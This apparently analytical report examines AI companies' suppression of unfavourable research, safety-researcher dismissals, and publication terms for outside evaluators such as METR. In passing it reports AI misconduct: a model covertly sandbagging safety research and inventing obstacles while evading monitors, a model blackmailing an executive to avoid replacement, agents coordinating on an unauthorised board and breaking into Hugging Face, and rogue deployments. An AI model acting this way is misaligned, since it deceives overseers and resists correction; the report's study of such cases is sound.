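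A later complaint concerned OpenAI's research on jobs. *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), a widely cited paper co-written by OpenAI researchers, estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers. Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, left in September 2025, frustrated by limits on what his team could publish. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which cites WIRED, he wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team had left in recent months. Anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on harms such as lost jobs, and preferred favourable findings, like a recent report that its AI saved workers 40 to 60 minutes a day.

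Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal message that he did not think the company should avoid hard subjects. But he argued that it was more than a research institution because it had put AI into the world, so "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". A spokesman denied that OpenAI suppressed research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji.

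Kwon's message could mean that OpenAI should propose remedies when it publishes bad news, or that it should withhold the news until it has a remedy. The first would improve the research, while the second could delay it indefinitely, since there is no agreed remedy for large-scale job losses. Neither eWeek nor Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* names a paper that OpenAI blocked, which makes the allegation hard to test. Gizmodo reports that Chatterji answered to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs and a former political adviser known for damage control. That doesn't prove anything about a particular study, but researchers who work for the person responsible for the company's reputation can probably guess which results will be welcome. Cunningham moved to METR.

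Google DeepMind has faced similar complaints. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic, and that staff found it harder to publish results that made Google's Gemini models look bad. One person said the company had stopped a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like retaliation against a competitor. Someone close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security flaws. Most of the reported changes seem to have been meant to protect new techniques from competitors. An embargo is easy to defend for that purpose, but much harder to defend when a paper contains only an unflattering comparison.

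### The dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. All three had worked on "monitorability", which is how far people can follow an AI model's reasoning by reading what it writes while it works.

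OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers became public on 1 October. Early coverage, including *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), repeated an allegation from The Wall Street Journal that the researchers had passed confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information by not following company procedures.

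On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied that they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found breaches of clear policies. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

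Each of the three gives a different account of the reason.

- Korbak says that OpenAI told him, in conversation and never in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. The head of safety said that the company no longer trusted him, and a guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang says that the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She had received access to the mailbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. The executive's messages appeared in her own inbox without a label, and when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
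- Balesni was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. He says that he kept his managers informed, had support from senior people, and removed sensitive details from documents before he sent them out. He believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety above its short-term corporate interests.

They also denied being the source of a 1 September article in The Information that reported concerns that a new technique made OpenAI's Astra model harder to monitor. They pointed out that the article had damaged their negotiations with other companies. OpenAI staff were apparently also saying that one or more of them had shared a board-level memo. They wrote that nobody had raised this with them before the dismissals.

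The strongest argument for the researchers is that the rules may have been unsettled. Korbak and colleagues say that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was writing the relevant policies during the investigation. If so, Korbak could have broken a rule that was not clear when he acted, and OpenAI's claim that its policies were clear would be wrong at least in his case. OpenAI could refute this by publishing the rule and the date it took effect, which should not require revealing any secret.

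But parts of the letter also support OpenAI's case. Balesni decided for himself which details were sensitive enough to remove, and a company can reasonably want someone else to make that decision, particularly when the documents are going to its competitors. Wang opened an email that she should not have seen, even if her explanation is right. OpenAI had different complaints about each of the three, which is consistent with an honest investigation that found several problems, but also with one that looked for reasons to dismiss people who were causing trouble.

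OpenAI's statement and Korbak's account could both be true. If Korbak told METR something about the incident that his managers wanted to keep inside the company, OpenAI could describe his dismissal as a matter of information security while he described it as punishment for talking to an overseer. The dispute would then be about whether METR needed the information to do its work, which outsiders can't judge without knowing what the information was.

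*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article, argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for doing so. It also reports that, according to Balesni, the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Koch and his two co-authors are not neutral, since they help AI whistleblowers and favour outside regulation. They are right that the timing was awkward, because only two days earlier OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord that included a commitment to work with an independent evaluator.

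OpenAI had earlier dismissed two safety researchers over alleged leaks, as The Decoder reported in April 2024 in *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, said the main accusation concerned a safety document he had shared with outside researchers for comment. *OpenAI #8*, a sympathetic commentary by Mowshowitz, relays Aschenbrenner's claim that such discussions were normal at the company and that dozens of former colleagues agreed. OpenAI said the concerns he had raised did not lead to his dismissal, much as it said about the three researchers in 2026. Two similar disputes could mean that the company uses confidentiality rules against critics, or that safety researchers often share more than their employer allows because they think of outside experts as colleagues.

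By early December 2026, OpenAI had apparently not said publicly which policy each of the three dismissed researchers broke, what information was involved or who received it. There was also no public sign of a lawsuit or independent inquiry that might establish these facts. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR or restrict outside evaluators. The company's November agreements with four assessors fell short of Altman's pledge, but they show that it did not abandon outside evaluation.

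None of the three dismissed employees says that OpenAI blocked a paper. The dismissals mainly concern a safety researcher's freedom to talk to outside overseers, but that freedom affects publication too, because an outside evaluator's report depends on what insiders are willing to explain. Wang thought her former colleagues would conclude that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, it could reduce that fear by setting out, as their letter asked, how employees may work with outside evaluators.

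### Unfavourable findings that companies publish

AI companies also publish findings that embarrass them. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, reported that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did worse work on safety research without saying so. After staff noticed the model dropping working solutions and making up obstacles, they gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety versions and about 16% in the others. The company's monitoring mostly failed to detect the underperformance, and its researchers could not find the exact cause.

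This is good evidence that OpenAI does not suppress everything unfavourable. The experiment depended on internal tasks and on staff who had watched the model at work, so an outsider would have struggled to discover the problem. OpenAI could probably have kept the problem secret, but it told customers and regulators that a leading model had quietly done poor work and that OpenAI's own monitors had missed it.

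Anthropic has published similar results. In 2025 its researchers tested leading models in a fictional office, where the models learned that an executive was going to replace them and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, as often as any competitor's model. OpenAI acknowledges in its documents on Astra that the model is harder to monitor than earlier ones, as even Koch mentions while attacking the company.

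OpenAI also let METR publish a critical account of the Hugging Face incident after reviewing it for confidential material. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms that, apart from marked exceptions, OpenAI removed no information important to the report's conclusions. The dismissed researchers themselves wrote that, until the week they lost their jobs, staff could raise concerns and disagree openly. They mentioned that 394 OpenAI employees had signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier*.

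That is hard to reconcile with what Kokotajlo, Brundage and Cunningham said about the same company. Perhaps OpenAI's culture improved, or its tolerance depends on the subject. When a company reports that its model misbehaved in a test, it also shows that it looks for problems and may be able to fix them. Forecasting that its products will put people out of work doesn't offer the same reassurance, because many customers pay for the products to do people's work. If so, a company could be very open about its models' faults but guarded about their effects on society.

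A disclosure is also weaker evidence of a company's openness when the company had little choice. According to Koch, OpenAI revealed its part in the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. OpenAI's reports on the incident still contained useful information, but we can infer little from their publication about what OpenAI would have done if nobody had noticed.

### Why neither record measures how often suppression happens

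Comparing the lengths of the two lists doesn't measure suppression, because neither has a known relationship to how much of it occurred. At Google, for example, Reuters found three papers whose authors had faced requests to soften criticism. Dean said that month that Google researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year. Dividing the first number by the second gives at most 1.5%, but that covers only the cases that reporters heard about. It leaves out papers that Google stopped altogether, and projects that researchers never began because they would first have had to consult the public relations team.

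Allegations can also exaggerate the problem. Every research organisation rejects weak papers, and some authors will wrongly blame censorship. A dismissed employee has a reason to call the dismissal retaliation, and the employer has a reason to deny it.

Nearly everyone who made these complaints under their own name had left the company or was about to. People who stay have more to lose, and the law may not protect them if they go to the press. The most effective restrictions can therefore produce the fewest complaints. OpenAI used its exit agreements for about five years, and they seem to have caused no public scandal until Kokotajlo refused to sign. Anyone counting complaints in 2023 would have found almost none and might have concluded that former employees were free to speak.

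A list of a company's unfavourable publications doesn't show how many unfavourable findings it withheld. A company that publishes ten embarrassing findings in a year may have made eleven or a hundred. Turner and colleagues could measure selective publication of antidepressant trials only because they had the FDA's files, and no regulator has comparable files on AI companies' internal safety studies.

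A company could create part of such a file by recording each study when it begins, each change that reviewers request, and the reason any paper is not published. An outsider could then check the record without the company publishing the studies. Much of the material already exists. For example, researchers exchanged more than 100 emails with Google's reviewers before their paper on personal data and copyrighted text came out.

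## What may outside evaluators of AI companies publish today?

Outside evaluators published plenty of criticism of AI companies in 2026, but usually with the company's consent. The contract terms that OpenAI has made public let it refuse publication altogether. METR has negotiated more freedom on some projects, though companies can still remove non-public evidence from its reports and strongly influence what it examines. Much less is known about the terms on which government institutes test models. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 seems to leave decisions about publication to the companies.

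### OpenAI's contracts with outside testers

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with organisations that test its models before release. It called the excerpts illustrative, so individual contracts may differ, and they may include protections that the excerpts leave out. Testers could not easily have published the excerpts first, because the terms of the agreements are confidential. They can presumably quote them now that OpenAI has made them public.

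One excerpt allows the tester to use its results for non-commercial research, teaching and academic publication, as long as it doesn't reveal OpenAI's confidential information without written permission. The tester must also submit the work "for review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure". The published wording of this approval clause sets no deadline for OpenAI's answer and no limit on its reasons for refusing. One of Olivieri's contracts was milder, because Apotex promised not to refuse unreasonably.

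The tester may not own the results. Under the excerpt, depending on the agreement, either the tester "retains" the right to use them or OpenAI "licenses back" that right. OpenAI could license the right back only if it owned the work, much as companies owned the data in most of the later Danish drug trials.

The definition of confidential information covers anything about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research that the tester learns on the job. It also covers the "Supplier Work Product", which seems to mean whatever the tester produces. A tester's own conclusions are therefore OpenAI's confidential information as soon as the tester writes them down. There are exceptions for information that is already public, that the tester already had, or that someone else was free to pass on. None of these covers an original finding about an unreleased model, because nobody outside OpenAI could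 have had it before the tester did.

The excerpts also make confidential the outputs of any model that is not public on the day the tester proposes to publish, and any results obtained by using it. This date helps testers, because a result can stop being confidential under this rule once the model is released. But the definition applies separately to every version and "snapshot" (a copy of the model saved during development), and testers often work on early snapshots.

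Suppose a tester finds in June that a snapshot of an OpenAI model lies to users, and OpenAI releases a later version in August. The June finding is still confidential because OpenAI never released the snapshot. If the tester repeats the experiment on the public version and gets the same result, this part of the definition no longer applies, but the tester still needs OpenAI's written approval to publish. If the public version doesn't lie, the tester may not be free to reveal that the earlier one did, even though this would help readers judge how reliable OpenAI's training methods are.

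Some model versions never become public. OpenAI gives certain testers "helpful-only" models, which answer any request, however harmful, so that the testers can measure what a model could do if its safeguards failed. Many of those answers should stay secret permanently, particularly in biology. The definition doesn't distinguish between dangerous recipes and the general finding that a model is good at producing them.

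Another excerpt seems to come from a different agreement, since it refers to a "Researcher" instead of a "Supplier" and has more generous terms. Confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. The researcher can also include results from a publicly available version of a model in a non-commercial paper without written approval. Someone bound only by these terms could therefore publish unflattering findings about the public version even if OpenAI objected.

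For an unreleased model, the two-year limit probably comes too late to matter, since the company may have replaced the model several times by then. The trade secret exception could last much longer, and what it covers is unclear. It would probably cover the details of how OpenAI monitors its models, but it would be hard to justify applying it to the fact that the monitoring failed a test.

The same excerpt permits disclosures required by law or court order, as long as the person disclosing tries to keep them narrow and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. It does not mention testers who go to a regulator voluntarily.

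OpenAI says its review is meant to protect confidential information and check facts. It lists three reports that testers published after such a review: METR's and Irregular's on GPT-5, and Apollo Research's on an earlier model, o1. These show that OpenAI has approved some reports, but not how often it refuses, because a tester could not publish a refused report and probably could not mention the refusal.

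The contract also gives OpenAI more power than it needs to protect its secrets and ensure accuracy. It could protect its secrets with a right to remove them, and correct mistakes with a right to comment. Requiring approval for accuracy is more worrying than requiring it for confidentiality, because the company and the tester may honestly disagree about what is accurate, and an approval clause lets the company being criticised decide who is right. Boots, for example, disputed the accuracy of Dong's study for four years.

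### How METR's terms changed

METR has tested or reviewed systems for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It takes no money from them, but it uses large amounts of free access to their models. It has described its publication terms for several of these projects, so readers can compare the terms.

| Project | Company's power over METR's public text | What METR disclosed about the result |
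|---|---|---|
| Early tests of GPT-4 and Claude | METR had no right to disclose its findings | METR said the tests were not audits |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Could remove its own non-public information, but could not veto the report | Some supporting detail removed |
| Review of Anthropic's February risk report, May 2026 | Could remove sensitive information or veto the whole review | Nothing removed |
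| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Could remove any non-public information | Direct quotations of the models' reasoning limited to thirty |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, October 2026 | Could remove evidence, but not METR's highest-level conclusions | Most of the evidence METR found most informative removed |

METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude while it was still part of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. METR later explained that the work was all "under NDA" and that it had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody formally expected the tests to affect the decision to release the models. The public learned about the GPT-4 work mainly from OpenAI's documentation, which mentioned that the testers had not received the final version and could not train the model further.

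METR published this explanation because people were describing it as an auditor. This mistake was useful to the companies because people could take METR's silence as reassurance, even though METR was not free to publish any criticism.

### The Frontier Risk Report

Four companies agreed to a much stronger arrangement for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies chose which non-public facts METR could reveal, and METR then wrote a public report that did not need their approval.

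The report was about "rogue deployments", in which AI agents run on a company's systems without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them hard to shut down. No company would have chosen to publicize that conclusion. Earlier agreements had required METR to submit some of its reports for approval, so publishing this one was progress.

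METR also set out how far the arrangement fell short of accountability. Until a company approved some non-public information for the report, it could make a silent exit, which meant leaving without the public learning that it had taken part. Four companies finished, and readers can't tell whether any others started. If the companies with the worst results are the most likely to leave, a report on the rest will make the industry look safer than it is, even if everything in the report is true.

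As long as a company can leave without embarrassment, an evaluator that wants to keep it has a reason to avoid a quarrel, even if the company ends up staying. METR acknowledged that it had a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It mentioned a redaction in the report only if it thought the redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it called this judgement subjective. The companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark these removals in the text.

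METR itself left out some criticism. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". This is concerning because METR said its need for good relationships with the companies had influenced the choice. Most careful writers would cut such a claim, but METR presumably would not have scrutinized a weak compliment as closely. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies, although a customer or regulator would have liked to know which had the weakest safeguards.

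A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy and told them it was giving notice, not asking for approval. It made small corrections in response to their comments. This part of the process seems fine, because it let the companies point out mistakes without letting them delay the report.

There were reasons to allow the silent exit. Nobody had run an assessment like this across several competing companies, participation was voluntary, and a company may have agreed to join only because it knew it could leave. METR called the project a pilot and said later ones should have clearer standards for what the evaluator and the public get to see.

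### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic writes reports arguing that the risk from its models is low, and asks METR to review them. It released the first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), alongside its own *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic shared drafts with METR both with and without redactions. This is valuable because a reviewer who has read the redacted passages can tell readers whether they change the argument. For another report in early 2026, METR saw five passages that the public version left out.

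METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, was the best test of Anthropic's tolerance for criticism. METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but thought Anthropic had not shown it. The company had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. On the key question, whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, the lowest answer staff could give was a chance of less than 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%.

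A confidentiality agreement gave Anthropic the right to redact sensitive information from the review. Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication because the two sides were still trying out the process. It used neither power. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redaction, but that had not fully happened by October, when Anthropic still had a veto over Jurkovic and colleagues' review of another report.

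Two other terms made the veto less dangerous than it sounds. METR could tell readers if Anthropic redacted anything, and it could say publicly from the beginning that a review was under way. If Anthropic had then blocked the review, outsiders would have noticed that it never appeared. A silent exit would have spared Anthropic that embarrassment, so a company that gives up the silent exit but keeps the veto may be taking a bigger risk than one that does the opposite.

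METR also kept a criticism on record even though it expected Anthropic to fix the error. Anthropic had written that no survey participant believed the model met the threshold. In fact, five of the 16 had first given other answers, and one of those five still had not directly answered the question after Anthropic contacted them again. METR called the statement inaccurate. Because it expected a correction, it removed the criticism from an updated version of its review but described it in an appendix. In an ordinary private review, the company would have corrected the sentence without readers learning that it had been wrong.

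The formal terms do not predict well how much readers see. Anthropic had a veto over the May review and removed nothing. In October it had less power over METR's text but removed far more, probably because the subject was different. Anthropic writes its risk reports for the public, so a reviewer can criticise their logic without revealing much. METR's October assessment depended on facts about the company's own research that competitors would want.

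A company's openness to evaluation can also make it look worse than its rivals. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, includes eight assessments from January to early November 2026 that each concern a single company's models, monitoring or risk reports. Six are about Anthropic and two are about OpenAI. These counts don't show that Google's and Meta's systems have fewer faults. Other companies may notice that METR's public criticism is concentrated on the companies that give it access.

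### The Hugging Face investigation

The August 2026 investigation raised a harder problem because OpenAI was asking outsiders to examine a serious failure of its own. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI agreed at the outset that they could describe the scope and terms of their work. METR reported that the company could redact any other non-public information.

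Nearly everything the investigators saw was non-public, so OpenAI could have redacted almost all of the evidence without a formal veto. How much a company can suppress this way depends on what it is allowed to redact. In practice, OpenAI let the investigators publish a detailed and embarrassing account of how about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that nobody had authorised. The two sides tried to agree on how to describe each redaction. Where they could not, METR could warn readers on the first page that something important was missing, but it reported no such gap.

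METR's private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty such quotations for intellectual property reasons. The investigators therefore paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases. Marking them was honest, but the paraphrases make the investigators' interpretation harder to check. A single word may change what an agent seems to have intended, and readers who see only a paraphrase have to trust the investigators' reading.

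OpenAI also commented on matters other than secrecy, and METR changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. METR said that it stood by its conclusions, but that it had been aware while drafting that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators after the next incident. No contract could entirely remove this pressure, because even if OpenAI had no right to change the report, it could still decide whom to invite next time.

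The scope limited the report at least as much as the redactions did. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the records it read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies, earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of its infrastructure. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) points out that an OpenAI team had seen message board activity in late May. The independent report therefore could not cover why the company had failed to act on that warning.

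Jackson and Ford accept that a narrow scope could be justified, since three people had only six days to study a huge amount of material. They object that the company responsible for the incident chose the investigators and decided what they could see. The criticism is fair, but it would have been much harder to make if METR had not been allowed to publish the scope.

Writing down the gaps also led OpenAI to fill some of them. OpenAI had first planned a two-day visit. It invited the investigators back after they raised questions in their first private report, and again after they noted in the second that the data were incomplete, this time giving them a fuller set. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, later said that the last visit had greatly changed their understanding of what the agents were trying to do. If the investigators had been able to publish only what they found,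 and not what was missing, their account might have been less accurate.

The investigators could say more afterwards, at least as individuals. Within days, one of them published an essay on Planned Obsolescence. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* called the incident a major warning and stressed that the opinions were personal. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony about the incident to the US Senate in September. In October, METR published a summary of a three-week attempt to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring. The attempt found several new weaknesses. OpenAI had by then dismissed its technical contact for METR, but the dispute over the dismissals did not prevent the summary's publication.

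### METR's rules for its own staff

An evaluator's employees may be less free to speak than its contracts with AI companies suggest, because the evaluator has its own confidentiality rules. METR tells its staff that any comments they make about AI companies must rest on public information alone, and that they should say so.

Under the policy, for example, employees may point out that a company's published safety policy lacks something METR recommends, or compare two models on a particular test. Outside METR's official communications, they should not say that a named company has nothing close to a certain capability, or that no company has anything close to it. Someone who had seen unreleased models could reveal a secret that way, even without mentioning any model. METR also warns staff that they can reveal secrets by confirming that they do not have access to a model, or by betting on a public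 forecasting site.

These are sensible precautions. A company will not show an unreleased model to an evaluator whose staff gossip about it, and METR restricts each model to the people working on it and refers to it by a code name. The drawback of the rule is that the people who know most about a company's unreleased systems have to speak about the company as if they knew only what is public. If a METR researcher calls a company's safety policy adequate, readers can't tell whether the researcher has seen private evidence that it isn't.

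Under the rule, an individual evaluator who disagrees with METR's official report also has no obvious way to explain the disagreement in public if it depends on private evidence. The Hugging Face investigators could publish personal views because the official report had already released most of the facts they needed.

### Apollo Research, the government institutes and the industry's guidance

Apollo Research's report on o1 went through the same kind of review as METR's on GPT-5. OpenAI presents its contract excerpts as typical of its agreements with outside testers, so Apollo probably accepted similar terms, although OpenAI does not say which organisation signed which contract. An organisation's reputation for independence is a poor guide to its right to publish. METR's agreement with OpenAI for one project gave OpenAI no veto over publication, but for another project METR needed OpenAI's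 approval.

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) probably have more bargaining power because they represent governments. OpenAI mentions its work with them separately from its outside assessments, so the published contract excerpts may not apply to that work. The institutes' agreements with developers do not seem to be public.

The reports about the United States mostly cover the government's access to models. In May 2026 CAISI reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate new models before release, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). In June President Trump signed an order for a voluntary system that would let the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, Newsday reported. In August officials were about to brief companies on the details but would not comment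 on whether the public would ever see those details, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

*The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, a commentator's blog post (Goryachev, 2026), describes the system as a trade in which companies submit their models and the government accepts confidentiality requirements and protects their intellectual property. The post also mentions a classified threshold. If that is right, the public may be unable to find out what the threshold is or which models have crossed it.

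Secrecy is easier to justify in government testing than in most commercial testing, because a government that studies how a model could attack a power grid should not publish instructions for doing so. But taxpayer funding does not guarantee that the public will see the results, just as it did not for the FDA's files on antidepressants. If an institute publishes no report on a model, readers cannot tell whether it found nothing or found something and shared it privately.

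The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, has published an account of how its members approach outside assessments. The Forum wants assessors to be independent in judgement, open about the limits of their methods and thorough in reporting their results. But it also expects them to sign confidentiality agreements and to receive "only the minimum information necessary". It does not say that they should be free to publish, and it leaves protocols for sharing findings to future work.

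This omission is strange, since the document is detailed enough to explain how to choose assessors and what kinds of test they might run. The Forum probably left it out because it treats assessments mainly as advice to the developer. An adviser needs access and expertise, but doesn't particularly need to tell the public anything. The Forum does mention that outside assessments can build trust, but they seem unlikely to build much if the developer decides which ones people read.

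### The White House accord and "employee-like access"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

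The outside evaluator's findings go to the board committee. Mascellino mentions no commitment to publish them, and a company could apparently do everything he describes and still keep every report secret. Reporting to the committee is better than reporting only to a manager whose product is behind schedule. But Toner's experience at OpenAI suggests that a committee member who repeats the criticism in public may be pressured to leave.

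The accord also creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its message as "police yourselves". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence means or how to deal with conflicts of interest. A company could therefore keep the promise with either a thorough inspection or a narrow check by the firm that designed its controls. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would profit from stricter standards, but her objection does not depend on that. She adds that evaluators need to be free to report unfavourable findings, though they could have that freedom without anyone outside the company reading what they report.

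The signatories did agree to meet regularly and set common standards, and the accord left open the possibility of turning its measures into law. They could still agree on publication terms, and would have the same reason to act together as the medical journal editors had in 2001. A company that gives evaluators more freedom than its competitors do will attract more public criticism.

Two weeks before the accord, Sam Altman had gone further in one respect, calling it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to Koch and his co-authors. The phrase is about what evaluators can see. OpenAI's employees see a great deal but publish only what the company approves, so an evaluator could have the same access and no more right to publish than they do.

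Even if OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors had fully met Altman's pledge, they would therefore not have settled what the assessors could publish. Better access can make that harder to settle. A tester who only sends questions to a model learns few of the company's secrets and can publish most of their findings. An evaluator who sits among the engineers, reads internal messages and watches how the company trains its models will find that much of the best evidence is confidential, as METR did at Anthropic in October.

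## What contract terms would protect publication and still keep legitimate secrets?

An AI company has good reasons to read an evaluator's draft before publication, but it can protect its legitimate secrets without a veto. A contract could give the company a short time to comment and a right to remove certain kinds of detail, and leave the decision to publish with the evaluator. METR's agreements in 2026 contained some of the terms below, but no AI company seems to have accepted all of them.

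### Why a company needs to read the draft

The best argument for company review is that an evaluator may not recognise a secret. A company's engineers might notice that two harmless sentences on different pages together reveal how much computing power a model needed, which an outsider would probably miss.

Keeping some commercial secrets may also help safety. METR concluded in its October assessment that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI in the research. White told the Commons committee that the redacted information could accelerate other developers. People who think AI is already advancing too fast have reason to want that information kept secret, whatever they think of Anthropic's commercial interests. But any company could make this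 argument about almost anything it knows, so someone outside the company needs to be able to test the argument.

Thieves may also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed in *Update on Security at METR* that attackers stole a key in March 2026 that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

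Limiting what an evaluator holds and who can see it is more useful than controlling its published reports. Such control would not have helped in METR's case, because thieves go after files. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and has new staff practise answering awkward questions (METR, 2026). Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material only to part of the team, on the company's premises and under a stricter confidentiality agreement.

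Some other details are dangerous to publish only until the company repairs a safeguard, while others, such as a model's instructions for growing a pathogen, will always be dangerous.

Evaluators also make mistakes, and the company may be the only other party that can spot them. For example, an evaluator who ranks a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly below one that answers 87 could easily be wrong. The first model would probably score between 74% and 89% on similar questions, according to the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026).

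### The example of software flaws

Security researchers have long used a practice called coordinated disclosure to handle information that is dangerous for a limited time. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and sets a date for publication. The maker can fix the flaw before then and can ask for a little more time, but it cannot forbid publication. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days the best-known deadline. The team allows a short extension when a fix is nearly ready, and shortens the deadline to seven days when attackers are already using the flaw.

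The deadline gives the maker more reason to fix the flaw quickly, because the maker can't postpone publication forever. It also protects the maker from a researcher who would otherwise publish at once. In 2025 Project Zero began naming the affected company and product about a week after reporting a flaw, without giving any technical detail, so people can know that a problem exists well before anyone explains it.

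A software company can often repair a flaw completely, but an AI developer that blocks one way of tricking a model may leave similar tricks working. The same trick may also work on competitors' models, including downloadable ones that their developers can't recall. The deadline should therefore apply differently to different parts of a report. Once the company has had time to comment, the evaluator should promptly publish the finding that a safeguard failed. It can explain the weakness after the company has repaired it or the deadline has passed. It should never publish instructions that would help someone build a weapon.

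### A review window instead of approval

Under a review window, the evaluator sends the company a draft and may publish after a fixed number of days. The company therefore can't block publication by refusing permission or delaying its answer. The 30 to 60 days that medical editors accepted seem too long for AI, because the company might have released the model by then. Two weeks is probably enough for the company to check the facts and ask for redactions, particularly if the evaluator reports serious faults as soon as it finds them.

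A company can still misuse the review period by sending hundreds of comments on the last day, supplying missing data only after reading the draft, or changing the model slightly and objecting that the report is out of date. The contract should therefore say that the review period does not pause, that silence counts as no objection, and that the evaluator must consider the company's comments but need not accept them. If the company thinks the evaluator is wrong, it can publish a reply alongside the report. Brundage and colleagues recommend much the same balance, with structured chances for companies to correct factual errors but no undue influence on conclusions.

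Under a firm deadline, an evaluator will sometimes publish an error that the company has already pointed out, and the company may lose customers as a result. But readers can judge the disagreement for themselves if they have both the report and the company's reply.

### A closed list of redactions

A right to redact "any non-public information", which Anthropic still had over METR's November review of its risk report, covers nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company. A closed list would let the company remove only particular kinds of detail:

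- trade secrets about how the company builds and trains its models
- the details of a security flaw, until the company repairs it or a deadline passes
- instructions that would help someone carry out a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack
- personal information, and secrets that belong to other companies

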